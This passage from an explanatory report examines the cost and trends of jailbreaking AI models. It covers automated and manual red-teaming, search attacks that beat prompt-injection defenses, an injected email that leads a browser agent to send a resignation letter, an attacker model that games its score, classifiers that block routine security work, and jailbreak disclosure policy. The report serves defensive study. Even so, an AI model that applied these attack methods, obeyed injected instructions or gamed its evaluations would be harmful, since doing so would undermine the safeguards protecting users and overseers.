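| Chao and colleagues, October 2023 | Vicuna | One harmful reply | under 3 cents | up to 90 | Writing the attacker's instructions; checking that answers are correct |
| Gohil, March 2025 | Nine models without added classifiers | One harmful reply of up to 512 tokens | about 1 cent | about 7 | Developing the seeds; account bans; checking replies by hand |
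| Davies and colleagues, February 2026 | Anthropic's classifiers | Reusable text that gets questions past the classifiers | $330 | 660,000 | Months of research; account bans; the separate jailbreak for the model |
| Davies and colleagues, February 2026 | OpenAI's input classifier | Same | $210 | 800,000 | Same |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Grok 4.5 | Success on at least 75% of requests in one domain | $58 | at least 630 | Building the toolkit; account bans; checking that answers are correct |
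| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same | $278 | at least 2,200 | Same |
| Timm and colleagues, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | above $14,200 | none found | Same, and all dynamic attacks |

The trend in these prices depends on which ones are compared, and they are prices for different things. The price rises 33,000-fold from Gohil's one cent in March 2025 to the UK institute's $330 in February 2026, then falls 82% to Grok's $58 in July 2026. The one cent was for a short answer to one question from a model with little besides its own training to protect it, while the $330 was for reusable text for getting many questions past a separate classifier.

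Converting both to a price per question doesn't solve the problem. An attacker who used the $330 text on 33,000 questions would also pay about a cent for each, not counting the cost of the questions themselves, but few attackers have that many. And Gohil's fuzzer might never have beaten the classifier, so its price per success there could have no upper limit.

The items in the last column may also cost more than the listed price. For an outsider who tried to repeat the UK institute's attack, research and lost accounts probably would.

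Measuring a trend would require running the same search on successive models, with the same requests, judge and threshold. FAR.AI's tests of two Grok versions come close. Random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3, and none on the two Claude and two GPT models. These results are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a newer model isn't always harder to break.

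### Falling model prices

Attacks might get cheaper even if safeguards stay the same, because AI itself is getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold per year. Scoring 75% on the GPQA science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

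A fall that fast could undo a lot of defensive work. UK AISI needed more than 20 times as many queries to beat the commercial classifiers it attacked as to beat its basic classifier. If all of an attacker's costs fell 13-fold per year, that fall would offset a 20-fold increase in queries in about 14 months.

But much of the cost doesn't fall that way. The estimate follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, so it assumes users keep switching to cheaper models. An attacker can switch to a cheaper attacker model and judge, but not to a cheaper target, because someone who wants Fable 5's help has to pay Anthropic's price for it. Suppose a search costs $100, with $80 going to the target's provider and $20 to the attacker model and judge. A year later, the $20 might have fallen to about $1.50, but the search would still cost about $81.50 if the target's price hadn't changed. The prices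 of accounts and expert labor don't follow the price of AI either.

The 13-fold figure is also an average. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that prices fell about 47% per quarter across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. None of these benchmarks tests persuasion, which seems to matter in attacks on other models. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the decline slows from 66% per quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32% two years later, or less than a fivefold fall per year.

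Safeguards have made some attacks take much longer. The time UK AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in biology rose about fortyfold between two systems released six months apart. At 13-fold per year, AI prices fall about 3.6-fold in six months. If the number of queries had grown as fast as the experts' hours, the attack would have become roughly 11 times as expensive. The comparison is crude because the two times measured different work, but it suggests that a company that invests heavily in safeguards for one domain can raise the price of an attack faster than cheaper AI lowers it. Without that investment, the price probably falls.

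### Measuring compute instead of money

One way to measure a model's resistance independently of changing prices is to count the arithmetic operations an attack needs. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) do this for ten small open models. They estimate that a model with *N* parameters (its adjustable numbers) performs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens, and they add up the operations for the target, the attacker model and the judge.

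The researchers ran three attacks on 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten queries each: the gradient method of Zou and colleagues, PAIR, and a set of fixed templates. The gradient method evaluates 128 possible changes to its attack string at every step, and a single step can take many times as much computing as a template. A success rate per ten queries does not account for this difference. The table shows the average number of operations, in trillions, that each attack needed per request to reach a 50% success rate.

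| Target | Gradient method | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of further training | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

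The templates' success rate after ten queries was nearly the same for the two Qwen2.5 models (99% and 94%), but breaking the larger model took 2.8 times as much compute. With the gradient method, it took 20 times as much. Most of that 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size rather than greater resistance. It has about 14 times as many parameters, so the attack would take about 14 times as much compute even with the same number of steps. On a hosted service, the attacker would pay whatever the provider charges.

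More training didn't always increase the computing an attack needed. The final version of Tulu 3 took half as much computing to break with templates as the version from the first stage of training. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B somewhat harder to break with PAIR and templates but much easier to break with the gradient method, possibly because the training used ordinary-language attacks. It also worked better for some subjects than others. With templates, reaching 50% success took about five times as much computing for harassment as for cybercrime.

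All of these attacks are cheap. On one graphics chip, the gradient method took 3 to 10 hours for all 200 requests, and the others took an hour at most. If the chip rents for a dollar an hour, the gradient method costs no more than 5 cents per request and the others no more than half a cent. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test large commercial models, added classifiers or attacks designed to beat a particular defense. Their method would still be useful for such tests because it would let researchers compare attacks from different years without adjusting for the price of AI, but it would leave out the cost of accounts and skilled labor.

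### Moving to the weakest model

Making one model expensive to jailbreak may not stop an attacker who is willing to use another. By the appendix's estimates, someone seeking help with chemical weapons would need about $102 to break Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 to break Fable 5 with the same method, so Fable 5's stronger safeguards would mostly lead that person to use Grok 4.5 instead. In biology, however, the search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models, so switching among them would not have helped.

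Attackers can also turn to open-weight models, which usually lack separate safeguards. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) point out in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that users can write the opening words of such a model's reply, an option that many hosted services can withhold. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times as easy to jailbreak as closed ones.

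In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, one attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, took about 150 minutes of an attacker's time. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, that would cost about $250 in labor, close to the price of a jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker could have spent less, because a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version still worked unchanged.

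The main drawback of switching to a weaker model is that it may not be able to do the job. NIST reports that US and UK government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, don't prevent it from helping to develop software exploits. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached 28.5. An attacker who needs the last few steps still has a reason to pay for a jailbreak of a stronger model.

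That reason may not last long. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If this continues, a safeguard on a leading model can keep a capability from a patient attacker for only about a year, unless developers of open models protect them better or leave that capability out. A year could still be valuable if, for example, defenders use it to fix vulnerable software.

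The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for these alternatives. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the scale scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures. The most important is how much the jailbreak adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. A jailbreak that was expensive to find can score zero on this measure if a less protected model offers the same help, and its score can fall over time as other models improve.

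## What automated attacks mean for manual red-teaming

In manual red-teaming, people attack a system by hand. The results, like a price or a severity rating, describe the system as it was at the time of the test. Programs are already better than people at repeating known kinds of attack every day. Groups of people still find attacks that programs miss, although the strongest model trained to attack now beats human red-teamers on average in its developer's tests.

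### What a manual exercise covers

Anthropic's tests of its classifiers are typical of large red-teaming exercises. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a bounty program in which participants try to write one jailbreak that gets detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models grade the answers against checklists, and an answer counts if it meets at least half as many criteria as the answer of a model without safeguards. Participants spent more than 1,700 hours in total on the latest round.

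Other exercises, like UK AISI's pre-launch tests, involve only a few experts and may last hours or days. Even public bounty programs may stay open for only a month or two and cover only one product or kind of attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call for programs that run all year and cover many kinds of harm.

Red-teaming findings apply to one model with one set of instructions and filters. If the developer retrains the model or changes its instructions or filters, an old jailbreak may stop working and a new one may appear. The same model can also have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* therefore recommends that developers report on each major version of a product separately.

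Findings can become outdated even if the product stays the same, because a different attacker may have better methods. Participants in Anthropic's program found no universal jailbreak for an earlier version of its classifiers, but experts outside the program found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

### A two-week exercise and a nightly run

Suppose a company often updates the cooking assistant that must refuse dessert recipes, and once a month an update accidentally creates a new way to get one. Known attacks can exploit nine of the year's 12 weaknesses, but exploiting the other three requires a new idea.

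At the end of each year, five experts attack the assistant for two weeks. At the $100 an hour assumed earlier, their 400 hours cost $40,000. A program could instead send 500 known attacks every night at 2 cents each, for $3,650 a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that the experts find every open weakness, that the program finds only those open to known attacks, and that the company immediately fixes whatever either finds.

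A weakness then stays open for six months on average before the experts arrive, so 12 weaknesses add up to 72 months of exposure. The table shows this total for each testing method.

| Testing | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly exercise only | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Nightly run only | 18 | 54 | 90 |
| Both | 18 | 18 | 18 |

The nightly run does much better at first, but the weaknesses it can't find accumulate. By the third year, the company would have been safer with the yearly exercise alone than with the nightly run alone. With both, the total stays at 18, and it would fall if the experts added their new attacks to the program's list.

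The program also needs people to check its results. If its judge wrongly marks one in a hundred failed attacks as successful, they will have about five false alarms to check each night. At five minutes each, that takes about 150 hours a year and costs around $15,000, four times as much as the queries.

### People and programs on the same targets

The most careful direct comparison of automated and manual attacks so far concerns prompt injection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Three change the model's instructions, three train the model on known attacks, four filter its inputs or outputs, and two use a hidden test to detect tampering.

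The researchers adapted their attacks to each defense and used plenty of computing power. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defenses. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning reached success rates of 98% and 100% on HarmBench requests against two defenses meant mainly to stop jailbreaks.

For prompt injection, they used a search program much like the fuzzers described earlier. One language model rewrites earlier attacks, and another rates each new version from 1 to 10 by how the target responded. The program keeps a varied set of the best attacks and builds on them, using up to 800 queries per scenario. Each scenario pairs a user's task with a harmful action that the attacker wants an AI agent to take. The table compares the search program with a fixed attack from a public test set, and its figures are shares of scenarios.

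| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
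| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

A developer who tested GPT-5 Mini only with the fixed attack would have concluded that it was perfectly safe, even with no added defense. But the search succeeded in about half the scenarios or more, whatever the defense.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote text for an AI agent to read, watched its reasoning and actions, and tried again. The search program was also tested on 29 of the contest's scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the program succeeded in 69% and failed in about nine.

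That comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run. The program's results varied a lot between runs, so several runs would probably have done better. A longer run might not have helped much, because progress usually stopped after 100 to 200 queries.

Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program. The program was roughly as good as a strong individual, though the participants did not put the same effort into every scenario. All 29 scenarios were prompt injections, so the result might be different for jailbreaks.

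People seem to have a clearer advantage in inventing new kinds of attack. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the program's output. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people discovered some of the most reusable jailbreak strategies, such as spreading an attack over several turns, and that automated methods had not produced these without help. However, people often miss the strange but effective strings of characters that gradient methods find.

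*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found a larger advantage for software on a set of AI security challenges, where automated approaches had a success rate of 69.5%, compared with 47.6% for manual ones. Automation helped most with challenges that required systematic exploration, while manual work sometimes did better where creativity mattered. Successful manual attempts were also often faster, by a factor of 5.2 at the median. If more skilled participants were more likely to use automation, some of the gap in success rates would reflect their skill.

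### Whether people can keep pace

The strongest evidence that human red-teamers are falling behind automated attackers comes from OpenAI. *GPT-Red* reports that the company took test environments for which people had written attacks, removed those attacks and had its trained attacker, GPT-Red, write new ones. GPT-Red's attacks succeeded substantially more often on average than the human ones. OpenAI adds that this doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every case. The average could hide environments where people did better, and the comparison would favor GPT-Red if people had written their attacks for earlier models.

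People can't match the volume of automated attacks, either. UK AISI's program probably sent queries about 200 times as fast as a participant in Anthropic's public challenge. A company couldn't hire enough red-teamers to repeat thousands of attacks after every update.

Skilled people still make automated attacks much better, as the expert did in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests. UK AISI's experts also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI's very large automated search.

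People can also catch automated attackers that game their scores. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacker was supposed to make the target produce a certain phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, because models tend to echo repeated text. This raised its score but provided no meaningful evidence about the defense. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to rule out such tricks.

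It therefore makes sense to have people look for new attacks, guide the software and check its results, rather than pay them to repeat known attacks. Gray Swan (2026), a security company, already identifies new techniques through ongoing contests for a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and builds those techniques into automated tests.

### Making attacks too expensive

Because guardrails have limits, Vassilev proposes making new attacks too expensive for attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the plan is to have red-teamers search constantly for new prompts, to update the guardrails against each one, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

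Whether a defense meets this standard depends on the attacker. A defense that raises the cost of a jailbreak from $100 to $10,000 would stop most individuals but not a government. The standard is also hard to verify, because the developer can only measure the cost of attacks it knows about, and someone else may have a cheaper one.

Nasr and colleagues apply a stricter standard, asking whether a well-resourced attacker can break a defense at all. They do not consider a defense truly secure if a group of graphics chips can beat it in a day. Their standard is a good test of whether a defense works as its designers say. Vassilev's is more practical for a company deciding what to deploy, since even an imperfect defense can keep out attackers with little money or skill.

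### Running attacks at every release

The simplest response is to run a set of attacks automatically after every change to a model, its prompt or an agent's settings. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-manager company 1Password, recommended this in comments to Help Net Security in March 2026. FAR.AI has published a minimal standard that lists attacks a leading model should withstand. All of them use public techniques that other leading developers already defend against.

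Tests that replay known attacks are cheap to run and good at catching old weaknesses that an update has reopened. However, they are a poor measure of progress, because developers train new models to resist the attacks they know about. When OpenAI replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on other models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. An attacker who adapted to the later models might have done much better than the replayed attacks did.

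A developer can reduce this problem by running both a fixed list and a search program at each release. Adding the search costs more and makes the results less consistent, so a small change in the success rate may be due to chance.

### Training an attacker and patching what it finds

OpenAI has gone further with Atlas, its web browser with a built-in AI agent. The main danger is again prompt injection, since the agent reads emails and web pages that strangers may have written. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before committing to one.

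In one demonstration, the automated attacker put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI says the automated attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. Its post doesn't include how often the attacks worked or how many attacks the human red-teamers found that the automated attacker missed.

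OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. Nasr and colleagues tested three defenses that had trained models on existing attacks, and all three failed against new ones, which suggests that the way a developer does this training matters. In earlier research on image recognition, training worked better when the attacker kept producing new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's method is closer to this, because it continuously trains new agents against its best attacker.

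The company's attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, an advantage that outsiders lack. The disadvantages are the cost of training a leading model as an attacker and the risk that someone steals it.

When attackers find jailbreaks faster, a developer has to patch faster to keep a system equally protected. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to find a new jailbreak after each patch, and the developer then needs 10 days to notice and fix it. The system is open to attack for 10 of every 40 days, or 25% of the time. If automation cuts the search to 3 days, the system is open for 10 of every 13 days, or 77% of the time. To get back to 25%, the developer would have to notice and fix each jailbreak within a day.

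Rushed patches can cause other problems. A filter that blocks the new attack may also block harmless requests, and a retrained model may become weaker against older attacks. An automatic test suite helps catch both problems if it includes ordinary requests as well as attacks.

### Better classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* shows that a developer can improve its classifiers while making them cheaper to run. Anthropic's previous system checked inputs and outputs separately, so an attacker could get an answer past it in a code that made sense only alongside the question. For example, if a cooking assistant were barred from discussing desserts, a user might tell it to call sugar "sand" and butter "clay", and a filter that checked only the reply would find nothing about desserts.

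Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply together with the question. This required more computation, so the company next had a small classifier check every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger one. In the final version, the small classifier's replacement is a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the model's internal activity whether a reply is becoming harmful. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already done most of the calculation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

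The table shows the four versions. A jailbreak is high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Version | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Real-world requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
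| Two-stage version | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the previous system in the table added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, as Anthropic's original classifiers did, the final version adds less than 1%.

The evidence that the final version is more secure is weaker. If it had been only as strong as the previous system, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. If it had been only as strong as the two-stage version, that chance would be 48%. Outside experts broke the two-stage version with automated tools, so the bounty results can't show that the final version would withstand the same experts.

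Anthropic also measured how much an attacker's disguises weaken the model, using two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The final version refused 0.05% of real-world requests. Anthropic compares this with the 0.38% it reported for its original classifiers, but the previous system in the table refused only 0.073%, so the improvement over that system is much smaller. These figures are for classifiers that cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people have a legitimate reason to ask about.

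Classifiers interfere more with legitimate users' work in cybersecurity. Anthropic says Fable 5's classifiers aim to block exploit development and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system), both routine work for security professionals. Nasr and colleagues found that simpler filters cause similar problems. Adding either PIGuard or Protect AI's filter to Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 74% to 39%.

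### Monitoring accounts

Classifiers become more useful when the developer also counts how often each account triggers them. Suppose a service bans any account with five flags in a month. If the classifiers flag one in ten of an attacker's queries, the account lasts about 50 queries. That would hamper a long search for a jailbreak, but not someone who already has a working one from elsewhere.

An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests a month would trigger an average of 0.5 flags at Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%. If flags came at random, about one such user in 5,800 would reach five flags in a month, so a service that bans users at five flags would wrongly ban about 170 out of a million every month. But flags would be concentrated among people such as toxicologists and security researchers, so many more of them could lose access. Staff can review accounts before a ban, but that takes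 time and exposes private conversations to more people.

Little public evidence shows how well account bans work in practice, partly because UK AISI ran its automated attacks from accounts that were exempt from bans. GovAI notes that today's evaluations focus largely on safeguards around the model and leave out parts of the wider system, including monitoring after release. A useful test would give red-teamers ordinary accounts and a fixed budget, then record how many accounts they lose before they succeed.

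### Rating jailbreaks when software does the searching

A developer that tests continuously will find more jailbreaks than it can fix at once, so it has to decide which are urgent. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a Jailbreak Rating Framework to set common criteria for cybersecurity and, according to Business Standard, has asked for comments by December 21, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes what the lowest and highest scores mean.

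| Measure | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | About what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires great expense, special access or specialized infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

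The first two measures make up a jailbreak's severity, and the other two make up its likelihood. The framework combines severity and likelihood into a rating from low to critical. A jailbreak with no capability gain can't get a high rating, however easy it is to find. The Forum advises against relying on the framework until the Forum has revised it.

Automation is most likely to change the score for ease of discovery. UK AISI's attack on Anthropic's classifiers took months of research and hundreds of thousands of queries, so it would score at or near zero. If someone published the attack program, a person with a few hundred dollars and enough accounts could find a similar jailbreak. The score should then rise, even though the model and the jailbreak haven't changed. Ratings therefore need dates, and developers should revise them when a better search tool appears or AI gets cheaper.

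Keeping a jailbreak secret may also provide less protection than its discoverability score suggests. In an earlier draft scale by Anthropic, a jailbreak could score zero for discoverability if a trusted person had reported it and kept it confidential. That is reasonable if finding it took rare insight, but if a program found it, another program might soon find it too, without any leak. A better way to estimate the score would be to run several search programs and measure how much each spends before it finds the jailbreak.

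### How outsiders can report jailbreaks

People outside the companies also find jailbreaks, and they disagree with developers about how to report and disclose them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that most researchers have no safe way to report a jailbreak. According to them, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a definite way to do so. For weapons-related jailbreaks, both companies required researchers to join a bounty program and sign a nondisclosure agreement. The agreement covered the researchers' findings even after the company had fixed the problem. Researchers who found an attack that worked on several companies' models could not be sure they were allowed to warn the other companies.

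Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that companies rate the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria. A company that advertises its model's resistance to jailbreaks has a reason to play down a successful one. It may also fear that a written record would help someone sue it.

Both authors have a stake in the dispute. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. But they accept that publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it could help criminals or terrorists, which is the best argument for some secrecy. They object that the agreements go further than this and last indefinitely.

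Google objects to bounty programs for jailbreaks for a different reason: it says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work by people from several fields. It asks users to report them through its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a few examples are sometimes enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. They tried Google's reporting tools and found no way to describe a jailbreak method rather than a single bad answer.

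Barton-Cooper and Gleave want other companies to copy a more open program for cybersecurity, which Anthropic had set up before their article appeared. Anyone can report a jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a nondisclosure agreement. Researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and they may tell other affected companies. The program doesn't pay them, and it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

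Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, rate them, alert every affected company and the government, and allow publication after a limited period. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an early tool that sends reports about AI systems to that center. CNAS would instead give the job to the US government, with NIST's AI testing center and the National Security Agency reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on other models and authorizing any publication.

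Automated search strengthens the case for a shared system for reporting jailbreaks, because a single program can find hundreds of them across several companies' models. It also makes the system harder to run. Many reports would describe versions of the same weakness, so a clearinghouse would need software to group them and experts to check which ones matter. The wait before publication would need to be long enough for companies to make a fix, but a long wait would be riskier if other people's programs could find the same jailbreak in the meantime.
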